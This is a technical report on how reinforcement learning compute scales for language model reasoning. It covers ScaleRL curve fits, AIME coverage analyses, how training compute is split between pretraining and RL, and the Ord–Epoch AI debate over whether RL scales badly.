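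The AIME reversals are weak evidence in either direction. On AIME 2024, the whole drop comes from two problems. The base model solved one in 3 of its 1,024 attempts and the other in 1, and the RL-trained model solved neither. On AIME 2025, the whole rise comes from two other problems, which the base model never solved. The RL-trained model solved one 24 times and the other once. A statistical test gives p = 0.5 for each year, so luck could easily explain the changes.

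On the two problems that the RL-trained model lost, some of the base model's correct answers may also have come from faulty working. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time and hit it about once on average. The base model was correct 3 times on one problem and once on the other, which is close to that average, although models do not guess evenly across all 1,000 numbers.

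The programming results are harder to attribute to luck. One CodeContests problem requires the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first, which makes the calculation fast. The Qwen model trained with RL on mathematics and coding never solved it, because all of its programs ran out of time. The same RL-trained model solved another problem, about switching on lamps, 74 times, while the base model never solved it. Over 377 problems, RL gained 12 that the base model had missed and lost 22 that the base model had solved.

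Cheng and colleagues checked whether the methods had changed by using a language model to classify the approaches in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The base model used an average of 3.24 distinct approaches per question, and the version trained with RL on mathematics used 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained version's answers took an approach absent from all 16 of the base model's answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model could never have used those approaches.

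Their mathematical model explains how RL could both widen and narrow coverage without adding new strategies. It treats answering a problem as choosing a strategy from a fixed list and then choosing the steps to carry it out. Under the model's assumptions, RL keeps the strategies that the training problems support most, preserves their relative probabilities, and eliminates the rest. Suppose a base model uses strategies X, Y and Z with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and the training problems support X and Y equally and Z less. After RL, the probabilities are 40%, 60% and 0%. The chance of solving a problem that only X can solve doubles, while the chance of solving one that only Z can solve falls to zero.

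Pass@k at large k depends heavily on the problems that the model solves about once in k attempts. If its success rate on a problem is 1 in 1,024, it has about a 63% chance of solving that problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. That chance falls to about 10% if the success rate is ten times lower, and success is almost certain if the rate is ten times higher. A small shift between strategies can therefore change coverage a lot while hardly affecting pass@1. The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it shows that wider coverage can be explained without new ones, but it cannot rule out that long runs create them.

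### What the starting model does to the width

On the AIME, RL seems to help in large part by making the model more reliable on problems it can already solve. With 64 attempts per problem, Qwen3-14B-Base solved 66% of the 2024 problems, close to the bottom of the upper line's band. Random guessing would have solved only about 6%. The model's pass@1 was 15.7%, so there were many problems it could solve but usually got wrong. After 200 steps of RL on mathematics, it solved 33.5% in one attempt, about the same as the base model's 32.3% with four attempts.

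The compute needed to go from competent student to olympiad level includes the pretraining that put those answers within reach, but a figure for RL compute alone leaves it out. With a weaker base model, the same improvement would take more RL, or RL might stall before olympiad level. A small RL figure can therefore reflect compute-heavy pretraining as well as an efficient RL method. The case for crediting RL with the gain is stronger on tasks like BoxNet, where RL roughly doubled or tripled pass@1 for the Qwen models and also increased coverage at 1,024 attempts.

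Counting total training compute does not solve the problem, because the total includes all of the pretraining without showing how much of it the crossing required. R1-Zero's width is tiny by that count, even though a much smaller pretraining run would probably not have produced a model that RL could take to olympiad level.

To isolate the effect of pretraining compute, a laboratory would have to apply one RL recipe to several base models that differed only in that compute. None of the runs here does this cleanly. Qwen3-14B-Base gained over seven times as many points on AIME 2024 as Gemma did from the same mathematics problems, but Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, and the two companies used different pretraining text. Like other base models of 2025, Qwen3-14B-Base may also owe part of its ability to pretraining text that contained solutions written by reasoning models.

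## Fitted scaling curves for reinforcement learning, October 2025 to 2026

Most of the widths so far come from plots read by eye or from a run with only a few published scores. An equation fitted to many checkpoints can give a more exact width and forecast how much a longer run would add. Khatri and colleagues, working mostly at Meta, published such an equation in October 2025. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the experiments behind it and named the resulting recipe ScaleRL.

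On problems like those used in training, their model made most of its gain within about one order of magnitude of RL compute. That result does not carry over to the AIME. For AIME scores from other open runs, straight-line fits give widths of 2 to 4.5 orders of magnitude, and S-shaped fits never reach the upper line.

### The ScaleRL runs and their forecast

Most experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model. Before RL, the team trained it on 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning, so the curves start from a model that had already learned to write long chains of thought. The RL training data was Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. In the standard setup, each step used 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 problems. Of the 80 chips, 64 generated attempts and 16 updated the model.

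Khatri and colleagues kept 1,000 problems out of training. Every 100 steps, they gave the model 16 attempts at each one and recorded the average pass rate as the validation score.

The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. The team fitted its equation to the scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the remaining scores closely followed the prediction. The method also worked on Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, where a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the scores up to 45,000.

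These forecasts covered fairly short ranges of compute. Doubling the compute is an increase of only 0.3 orders of magnitude, and according to the fitted equation, the 8B model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours. The equation predicted that it would reach 98% by 100,000, which would add about 3 points at most. The result confirmed that the curve flattened where the equation predicted, but it did not test whether the equation could forecast a large gain.

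The predicted final pass rate still depended on the choice of equation. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, predicted 100% when fitted to scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and 74% when the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours. The ScaleRL equation predicted 64.5% for both ranges, close to where the run levelled off.

### The equation and the width it implies

The equation describes an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic compute axis:

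R − R0 = (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote, the pass rate the curve approaches as compute grows, so A − R0 is the most the run can gain. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half that gain. The exponent B sets how quickly the curve rises around that midpoint. With B = 1, the model has made 9% of its gain at a tenth of Cmid and 91% at ten times Cmid. With B = 2, the figures are 1% and 99%.

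To get a width, let f be the fraction of the total gain made so far, (R − R0) / (A − R0). Rearranging the equation gives

f / (1 − f) = (C/Cmid)^B

Write this once for the upper score, sU, and once for the lower score, sL, then divide the first by the second. Cmid cancels. Taking logarithms and dividing by B leaves

W = (1/B) × log10[(sU − R0)(A − sL) / ((A − sU)(sL − R0))]

As the gain goes from 10% to 90% of its total, the ratio f / (1 − f) rises from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. Since log10(81) is 1.91, the width is 1.91/B.

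Khatri and colleagues report B = 2.01 for ScaleRL, which gives a width of 0.95 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 9. When they replaced only the loss function with an older one called DAPO, B fell to 1.77 and the width rose to 1.08 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 12. Both exponents come from refits that fixed the asymptote, A, at its average over all the runs compared, so that differences in A would not affect the comparison of B. Both widths are for held-out training problems, not AIME.

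The 100,000 GPU-hour run had a B of 1.70 in its own fit, which gives a width of 1.12. It made 10% of its gain by about 3,000 GPU-hours and 90% by about 40,000. The 10% point is less certain in the standard setup, because the fitted curve reaches it at about 810 GPU-hours and the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500, when the pass rate rose almost linearly.

Epoch AI has since used the ScaleRL results to answer Ord's argument that RL scales badly, but the ScaleRL width of about 1 order of magnitude is not directly comparable with the 3 on OpenAI's plots, because the two widths cover different increases in score. The ScaleRL width covers the rise from 10% to 90% of a run's total gain, which may be a small improvement if the run has little to gain. For a model that starts at an assumed 30% and levels off at 61%, it means rising from 33% to 58%, or 25 points, compared with 46.7 points between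 the AIME lines. Khatri and colleagues do not state the starting score, R0, so their fits give widths between fractions of the gain and not between two chosen scores.

### When the upper line is above the asymptote

The width grows without limit as the asymptote A falls towards the upper score, because A − sU approaches zero. If A is at or below the upper score, the run never reaches that score, so the width is undefined. The table uses the two AIME lines, 33.3% and 80%, with an invented starting score of 15% and a B of 2.

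| Asymptote | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.58 |
| 85% | 0.78 |
| 83% | 0.88 |
| 81% | 1.11 |
| 80% or lower | never crosses |

Three repeats of the standard ScaleRL run suggested a margin of error of about 2 points in the asymptote, A. If the fitted asymptote were 81%, the width could be 0.88 or more, or the curve might not cross at all. A laboratory could not tell from such a fit whether to extend the run or change the recipe.

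The highest asymptote in the ScaleRL study is 71%, for Scout, so none of the study's fitted curves would reach 80% on the validation problems. The human lines do not apply to these problems, however, because their difficulty differs from that of the AIME.

### AIME scores in the ScaleRL runs

Khatri and colleagues also tested both models on AIME 2024 during training. They report that scores rose consistently and that the larger model scored much higher. They published the AIME curves as plots without fitting the equation to them, so the study has no AIME exponent or slope to compare with the validation figures.

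The paper's other observations show that the two slopes can differ. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the validation score kept rising, so a width taken from the validation curve would miss that plateau. Raising the batch size from 768 to 2,048 slowed progress on the validation problems at first but gave much better scores on outside benchmarks at every stage.

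### What raises the asymptote and what steepens the curve

The table gives the fitted values for several ScaleRL runs, with the width between 10% and 90% of the gain calculated from B.

| Run | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B | A | Width, 10% to 90% of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8B run | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% | 0.99 |
| Batch size of 512 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 60.5% | 1.08 |
| Batch size of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% | 1.12 |
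| Longer outputs | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% | 1.01 |
| Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% | 1.16 |
| Mathematics and coding, mathematics score | 2,896 | 2.05 | 59.5% | 0.93 |
| Mathematics and coding, coding score | 1,675 | 1.09 | 61.5% | 1.75 |

Raising the output limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 lifted the asymptote by 3.5 points but more than quadrupled Cmid. The larger batch size had a similar effect. Both runs looked worse than the standard run early on and overtook it later, so a laboratory that compared them after a few thousand GPU-hours would have chosen the standard settings, despite their lower asymptote. Khatri and colleagues therefore recommend choosing settings first for their asymptote and then for efficiency.

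Calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers gave the largest gain of any single change, raising the asymptote from 52% to 61%. The chips that write attempts and the chips that update the model run different software, which calculates slightly different probabilities for the same token. These differences distort the probability ratio in GRPO and similar algorithms, and the 32-bit calculation reduces them.

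The loss function, which turns rewards into adjustments to the model, also affected the asymptote. DAPO's loss, like GRPO's, clips updates. A newer loss called CISPO lets the model keep learning from tokens that clipping would exclude, but limits their weight. In the early experiments, CISPO raised the asymptote by a large margin.

These effects shrank in the complete recipe. The team removed one component at a time from ScaleRL and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the versions, including the one with DAPO's loss and the one without the precision fix, reached similar asymptotes and differed mainly in efficiency. The precision fix still helped when the team trained Scout. A component's effect on A therefore depends on the rest of the recipe and on the model.

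Some changes mainly save time. In ScaleRL, some chips keep generating attempts while others update the model, so fewer sit idle. Training this way reached a similar asymptote with less compute.

The equation assumes that training stays stable, but a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours because too many attempts hit the length limit before finishing. In runs with the standard batch size, instability typically began when 10% to 15% of attempts were cut off, and scores did not recover without intervention.

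The coding curve is 1.75 orders of magnitude wide, compared with 0.93 for the mathematics curve from the same run. R1-Zero also made less progress in coding than in mathematics.

### Straight lines and S-curves on the AIME

In the Berkeley study, Cheng and colleagues fitted curves directly to the AIME scores of their two Qwen3-14B runs up to step 200. They tried both the ScaleRL equation and a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. The widths in the table come from the straight-line fits, with a lower line of 33.3% for AIME 2024 and 40% for AIME 2025.

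| Training problems and test | Points per order of magnitude | Width from the straight line | Asymptote of the S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 36.1% |
| Mathematics and coding, AIME 2024 | 21.9 | 2.1 | 46.6% |
| Mathematics, AIME 2025 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 26.2% |
| Mathematics and coding, AIME 2025 | 10.9 | 3.7 | 35.8% |

The straight-line fits give some widths below and some above the 3 orders of magnitude from OpenAI's plots. On AIME 2024, they reach 80% at about 160,000 GPU-hours for the run that included coding and about 13 million for the run on mathematics alone. The S-curves never reach 80%, and on AIME 2025 they also stay below the lower threshold. Yet both shapes fit the observed scores about equally well, each explaining at least 98% of the variation in both runs on AIME 2024.

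Cheng and colleagues continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the total compute, to see whether the straight line or the S-curve predicted better. For a doubling of compute in the run with coding problems, the straight line predicts a gain of about 6.6 points on AIME 2024, and the S-curve predicts about 1.2. That run flattened, as the S-curve had predicted. The mathematics run, for which the straight line predicts 3.9 points and the S-curve 1.5, stayed closer to its straight line. The smallest width in the table, 2.1, is the least trustworthy because it comes from the straight line for the coding run, which soon fell below that line.

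The flattening does not prove that the fitted asymptotes are real limits, and Cheng and colleagues caution against reading them that way. Small differences in the shape of the early curve can change the asymptote greatly. On MATH500, both runs scored between 87% and 89% at step 200, but the mathematics run has a fitted asymptote of 100%, the highest value the method allows, while the run with coding problems has one of 90.4%.

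Their theory of strategy choice offers a reason why the two shapes are so hard to tell apart. Over a short range, both closely approximate the progress the theory predicts, with errors that grow with the square of the range. The proof assumes a single training problem, so it explains why both shapes fit well over short ranges but doesn't show which would hold over the two or more orders of magnitude between the human lines.

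A curve's slope in points depends on its total gain as well as its exponent, so a large exponent does not always mean a steep curve. The AIME 2025 curve for the mathematics run has the highest B of the four S-curves, 1.71, but the lowest straight-line slope in the table. Its fitted gain is only 12 points, from 14.0% to 26.2%.

The unit of compute changes B as well. On AIME 2024, measuring in steps instead of GPU-hours raises B from 1.23 to 1.61 for the mathematics run and from 1.56 to 2.55 for the other. The compute range between 10% and 90% of the gain narrows from 1.55 to 1.19 orders of magnitude for the mathematics run and from 1.22 to 0.75 for the other, again because attempts became longer during training.

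### Dividing a fixed budget of attempts

A run's curve can also flatten because its settings suit a smaller budget. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues looked for the best settings at each compute budget. (This Cheng is not the lead author of the Berkeley study.) They measured compute as the total number of attempts, which is the number of problems per step times the attempts per problem times the number of steps.

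The main experiments trained the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B on two sets of problems: easy ones, which the model could already solve 30% to 60% of the time, and hard ones, which it could solve at most about 6% of the time. The number of attempts per problem ranged from 8 to 2,048.

The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget. Runs with few attempts per problem improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with many attempts started slowly and kept improving for longer. On easy problems, the best number stopped rising at 512. On hard problems it stopped earlier, because the model learns nothing from extra attempts at a problem it never solves, and the compute is better used for more training steps.

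More attempts mainly increased the share of problems that the model solved four times out of four on the easy set, and at least once in four on the hard set.

A curve that joins the best run at each budget is more like those for pretraining, and its width can differ from that of any single run. A run with few attempts per problem may level off below the upper line, while a run with more attempts could cross it. A run with many attempts reaches the lower line late, so its width looks too small compared with that of the joined curve. OpenAI's plots might combine several runs in this way, whereas R1-Zero and ScaleRL used a fixed number of attempts per problem.

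Khatri and colleagues found little effect from this setting, but they varied it only from 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed. Cheng, Xie and colleagues tested a much wider range. They counted attempts regardless of length, but report that counting tokens instead produced the same trends.

### Model size and pretraining

A larger model can need much less RL compute to reach the same performance. Scout outperformed the 8B model's result with one sixth of the RL compute, or 0.78 orders of magnitude less. Its exponent was slightly lower than that of the long 8B run, so the advantage came from its higher asymptote.

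With a higher asymptote, moving between two fixed scores also takes a smaller proportional increase in compute. If both models had started at 30%, going from 40% to 60% would have taken an increase of 0.71 orders of magnitude for the 8B model and 0.56 for Scout. This saving doesn't account for the extra compute needed to pretrain the larger model.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared more sizes by applying one RL recipe to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured L, the share of held-out mathematics problems that the model fails, and found that it falls as a power of compute:

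log L = −k × log C + E

The constant k measures how efficiently a model learns, and E sets the height of the curve. If the AIME followed this law, the width would be the compute needed to cut failures from 66.7% at the lower line to 20% at the upper line, which is log10(66.7/20) / k, or 0.52/k. A width of 3 would require a k of about 0.17, so each tenfold increase in compute would remove about a third of the remaining failures.

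Larger models had a higher k, so their widths would be smaller. But the benefit diminished with size. For a model with N parameters, Tan and colleagues fitted

k = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

N0 is the model size at which k is half of its maximum, Kmax. Under this formula, making the model bigger cannot reduce the AIME width below 0.52/Kmax. The gains slowed noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32B model beat the 72B model because it could complete more training steps for the same compute.

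The power law fits the runs of Tan and colleagues very closely, but it has no asymptote below 100%. Power laws overestimated the ScaleRL run for this reason, and this one could also overestimate results if the runs continued much longer. The same form of curve fit Llama 3 models, although the 70B version peaked at about 50% on the held-out problems, compared with 59% for Qwen2.5 72B.

Running out of problems may cause flattening less often than one would expect. With total training held constant, the team could repeat a smaller set of problems up to 25 times without significant harm. At 100 repetitions, the model began to overfit.

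A larger model trained on the same text also receives more pretraining compute, so comparing model sizes does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied model size and pretraining compute separately in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess for most of the work because small models can learn it with little compute and a program can check every move.

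The researchers trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves of human games, then trained them on worked analyses of chess puzzles. For the comparison with reinforcement learning (RL), they used four model sizes, saved copies of each at 8 to 11 points in pretraining, and applied the same RL recipe to every copy. The model earned a reward only if it found every move of a puzzle's solution.

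For a given amount of RL compute, a model's pretraining loss (its error in predicting the next token) predicted its score after RL well. Models with more pretraining also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and this gain rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The same pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

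The RL width therefore depends partly on pretraining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gains 12 AIME points per order of magnitude of RL compute, and that ten times as much pretraining text raises the rate to 16. With the same RL method, the width between the AIME lines would fall from 3.9 to 2.9 orders of magnitude.

Shen and colleagues also worked out how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. At small budgets, almost all of it should go to pretraining, because RL achieves little with a weak model. As the budget grows, additional pretraining brings smaller gains and the best share for RL rises. For the model with 20 million parameters, that share rose from 5% to 32%. These shares are best for success in a single attempt. When the larger models had 16 attempts per puzzle, RL barely improved their scores, and more pretraining was often the better use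 of compute.

The chess experiments used at most 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP for pretraining, about 1/46,000 of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Returns to RL may not keep rising with pretraining up to DeepSeek-V3's scale, particularly since Tan and colleagues found that the benefit of larger models was levelling off beyond 32 billion parameters.

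## The dispute over whether reinforcement learning scales badly, October 2025 to 2026

The fitted curves predict what performance a run will reach, but not whether RL is a good use of additional compute. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* argued in October 2025 that it soon would not be, estimating that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. If that held on the AIME, the RL width would be three times the pretraining width. The estimate multiplies an exchange rate between RL and inference by one between inference and pretraining, and the evidence for the second is much weaker.

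### From the o1 plot to a factor of a million

Ord starts from the two panels OpenAI published for o1. In the inference panel, 100 times as much compute per answer raises the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. The RL panel is about half as steep, so the same gain takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute therefore raises the score about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer.

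He then looks for the same pattern in other models and tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, improved about as quickly with longer answers on an AIME-style test, and so did several OpenAI models on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. Other combinations of model and test level off below 80% or have a different, often shallower, slope.

Ord checks the RL side by comparing successive OpenAI models. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a software engineering test. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has not disclosed one. Ord infers the increase from the pattern, so GPT-5 adds little independent support for that pattern.

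For the link to pretraining, Ord cites two older works, Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) and a 2023 report for Epoch AI by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, for the estimate that matching 100 times more training takes about 1,000 times more inference. Three orders of magnitude of inference correspond to six of RL, which gives the factor of a million. He chose a hundredfold increase in pretraining because each GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly that much more than the one before. He calls the result an educated guess, and Oxford's repository lists his preprint as not peer reviewed.

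### Whether the exchange rate applies to the AIME

Ord's rates imply a slope and a width on the AIME for each kind of compute.

| Kind of compute | Points per order of magnitude | Width between the AIME lines |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 30 | 1.6 |
| RL | 15 | 3.1 |
| Pretraining, from the exchange rate | 45 | 1.0 |

The pretraining slope is much steeper than the slopes of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 base models on MATH, which average about 20 points per tenfold increase in pretraining. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in pretraining would add about 39 points, and RL could match that gain with an increase of about 400-fold rather than a millionfold. The slopes for different parts of the two families range from 12 to 26 points, which puts the required RL increase anywhere from 40-fold to 3,300-fold.

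The AIME curve may be steeper than the MATH curve, so this comparison does not refute Ord. Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning training was worth about ten times more pretraining also implies a width of about 1. But an exchange rate from board games is a poor basis for choosing between these figures, because extra inference in a board game usually goes into examining more possible moves, whereas a reasoning model uses it to write a longer argument. Both of Ord's sources also predate o1, so neither could measure that kind of inference.

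Another problem with the exchange rate between RL and inference is that the value of inference depends on how much RL a model has had. GPT-4o gained only 4 AIME points when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. At 30 points per order of magnitude, 64 times the inference should have added 54. Voting uses compute less effectively than a longer chain of thought does, and even o1 gained only 9 points from it. But GPT-4o had no reasoning training to help it use a longer chain. The rate can therefore hold only between models that have already had some RL.

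One reader of Ord's essay asked whether, if Grok 4, xAI's 2025 reasoning model, had 10,000 times as much RL as an earlier version, the earlier version could match it by thinking 100 times longer. The reader doubted it, because training seems to raise the level at which extra thinking stops helping. Ord agreed that RL makes longer thinking useful, but argued that most of RL's benefit comes from that longer thinking, so a company that pays for RL once must also pay for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

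### Why RL looked cheap

RL gave large gains for little extra compute because it started as a tiny share of total training compute. Ord supposes that RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3, in which case the tenfold increase would have raised total training compute by only 9%. To get the same improvement from inference, OpenAI would have had to triple the compute used for every answer.

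The same tenfold increase becomes expensive as RL's share grows:

| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute multiplies by |
|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% to 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 |

Grok 4 may have been the first large model to reach the 100% level. In the July 2025 launch video, xAI showed a chart in which Grok 4's RL compute appeared about equal to its pretraining compute. The chart had no numbers, so the shares are approximate. If each is counted as 1 unit, ten times the RL raises the total from 2 units to 11, which gives the factor of 5.5.

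Whether a tenfold increase in RL compute is worthwhile depends on how much the company spends on deployment, meaning answering users' questions. The increase adds 4.5 times the previous training bill, while tripling the tokens per answer adds about twice the deployment bill. RL is therefore cheaper if deployment costs more than about twice as much as training. For the next tenfold increase to be worthwhile, deployment would have to cost about 21 times the original training bill. Ord notes that leading companies already spend more on deployment than on training, so one more tenfold increase could pay for itself, but two probably would not.

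A millionfold increase in RL compute from Grok 4's level would multiply total training compute by about 500,000, which Ord rounds up to a million. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, and Ord illustrates the increase as replacing each GPU with five data centres of that size and using five years of the world's electricity. He concludes that RL alone cannot deliver another improvement as large as the step between GPT models. If RL compute instead rose 400-fold, the figure from the MATH slopes, total training compute would rise about 200-fold.

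Ord softened his conclusion slightly within a month. In the October essay, he allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability, from ten times as much RL as GPT-5. In the November preprint, he allowed for "another jump or two", from 10 or 100 times as much. He also changed his statement that the field "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence to "may be losing". He had acknowledged to a reader that the original wording was stronger than he intended.

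### Better reasoning and longer reasoning

RL can improve a model's answers at a given length and teach it to make good use of longer answers. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) compares the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Anthropic's October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, commonly called Sonnet 3.6, to separate these effects. Ord assumed that Anthropic had made Sonnet 3.7 from Sonnet 3.6.

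He plotted Sonnet 3.7's score against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis, and drew a straight line through the points. He then read off the score on the line at Sonnet 3.6's token count. The difference between that score and Sonnet 3.6's actual score is the gain at a fixed length. The further rise along the line is the gain from longer thinking.

| Test | Gain at fixed length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
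|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |

On MATH Level 5, the longest chains of thought had about 30 times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6's answers. Epoch AI had used the same data to attribute about half of the improvement to RL and half to longer reasoning. It measured RL's contribution with Sonnet 3.7's thinking mode off, but the model still wrote answers about twice as long as Sonnet 3.6's. Ord's method corrects for that extra length.

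The OTIS result is the least certain because Sonnet 3.6 scored near the bottom of the scale, where a straight-line fit is unrealistic. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and longer thinking still accounted for most of the gain. If Anthropic built Sonnet 3.7 on something better than Sonnet 3.6, the gain from RL at a fixed length would be even smaller than he estimates.

The split also depends on which change Ord makes first. He adds RL at the old answer length and then lengthens the answers, so he credits any gain that requires both to longer thinking. If he had lengthened Sonnet 3.6's answers first, they might have improved very little, as GPT-4o's did with voting, and he would then have credited most of the gain to RL. The percentages measure how much of the improvement users get only by paying for longer answers, but not how much would have happened without RL.

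When answers get longer during training, the training curve combines the gain from longer answers with the gain from training at a fixed length. If longer answers produced half of the rise between the two AIME lines, holding length constant would halve the slope and double the width from 3 to 6.

The OTIS percentages can't serve as that correction. They describe the step from a model without reasoning training to a first reasoning model, when the model first learns to use long chains of reasoning. s1 made a similar step with a thousand worked examples and no RL of its own. Further RL on a model that already reasons at length may have a different effect. Applying the percentages anyway gives an absurd result: if only 8% of the slope on OpenAI's o3 plot remained at a fixed length, the width would be about 37 orders of magnitude.

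Ord's comparison of o1 and o3 is better evidence for that later stage. If ten times the RL raises scores as much as three times the tokens, it adds about 15 AIME points at a fixed length, which implies a width of 3.1. That is close to the width of 3.0 from the o3 plot, so longer answers may have contributed little to the slope of that curve. But other improvements to o3 could also have reduced the tokens it needed, in which case RL contributed less and the width at a fixed length is greater than 3.1.

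### Whether RL learns too little from each attempt

Ord also offers a reason for RL to scale badly. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token it predicts, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

A commenter pointed out that this could explain why RL needs so much compute, but not why its curve is shallow. If every RL run needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for the same progress, the curve would shift to the right without changing its slope or width. It would become shallower only if RL lost efficiency faster than pretraining as training continued.

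Reinforcement learning could scale badly for three reasons. Attempts get longer during training, so each right-or-wrong mark takes more compute. Marks also become less informative as the model improves. A mark carries one bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0.08 bits at 99%. The model may also begin to learn features of its training problems that don't help on the test. Limiting answer length would reduce the first effect, and harder, more varied problems would reduce the other two.

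Ord accepted that his explanation did not fit his exchange rates. He calculated that steadily lengthening attempts, like R1-Zero's, would halve the slope, whereas his exchange rates make RL three times shallower than pretraining. The commenter guessed that RL would eventually be 1.5 to 2 times shallower, partly because companies would spend more on good problems once compute became expensive. With an RL width of 3, that guess implies a pretraining width of 1.5 to 2, which is between Ord's figure and the middle of the range from the MATH slopes.

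### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that extra inference is often more efficient than extra RL on tasks a model can already solve with more thinking, and that much of RL's benefit comes through longer outputs. But it adds that RL also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of inference could solve before. Ord's exchange rates don't apply to those tasks, because there is no equivalent amount of inference.

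Epoch AI mainly objects that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. Ord reads slopes from a few points on a plot with no numbers on its horizontal axis, and outsiders do not know the details of the runs. The missing numbers matter less because OpenAI later published a labelled version of the plot, which confirms the range Ord inferred. The other concerns remain. All the RL curves he uses come from one company, and nobody outside it can check whether the model's thinking time changed along them.

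The reply also argues that better algorithms have probably made RL curves steeper since o1 and o3. Khatri and colleagues found that ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero. Doubling the slope of OpenAI's curves would reduce the AIME width from 3 to 1.5 and bring RL level with inference in Ord's comparison. But Epoch AI notes that the ScaleRL runs used much less compute than o1 and o3. Their fitted curves also do not cover the AIME. The ScaleRL results show that the slope depends on the recipe, but they do not show how steep OpenAI's current curves are.

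OpenAI had little reason to make its early RL efficient while RL was a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI thinks better and more varied training tasks have improved the slope since then. It also says much recent work has gone into extending RL beyond mathematics and coding, so newer models may improve less on the AIME than elsewhere.

Even if RL's gains require longer answers, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a test of very difficult math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of only about 3 in eight months, which is equivalent to about 5 a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate,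 a task that costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

Several changes contribute to the fall, including cheaper chips, distillation into smaller models, and more concise reasoning. Epoch AI cautions that these smaller models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so the trend may overstate the savings. The trend also doesn't contradict Ord's estimate of the slope. RL itself may be one reason newer models need fewer tokens, and cheaper answers after release do not reduce the compute needed to train the model.

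### RL's share of compute and the expected slowdown

Epoch AI had predicted in 2025 that growth in RL compute would soon slow. If RL compute continued to grow tenfold every three to five months, as it had between o1 and o3, it would reach the total compute of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year.

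This forecast used DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated 6 × 10^23 FLOP, to gauge the scale of RL at the time. The largest training runs used more than 10^26 FLOP, so RL compute had to grow by at least 2.2 orders of magnitude to catch up, which would take about 7 to 11 months. If RL instead started from about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, the estimate for R1-Zero based on DeepSeek's published settings, the gap would be 4 orders of magnitude and would take 12 to 20 months to close. Leading American laboratories may have started with more RL compute than DeepSeek.

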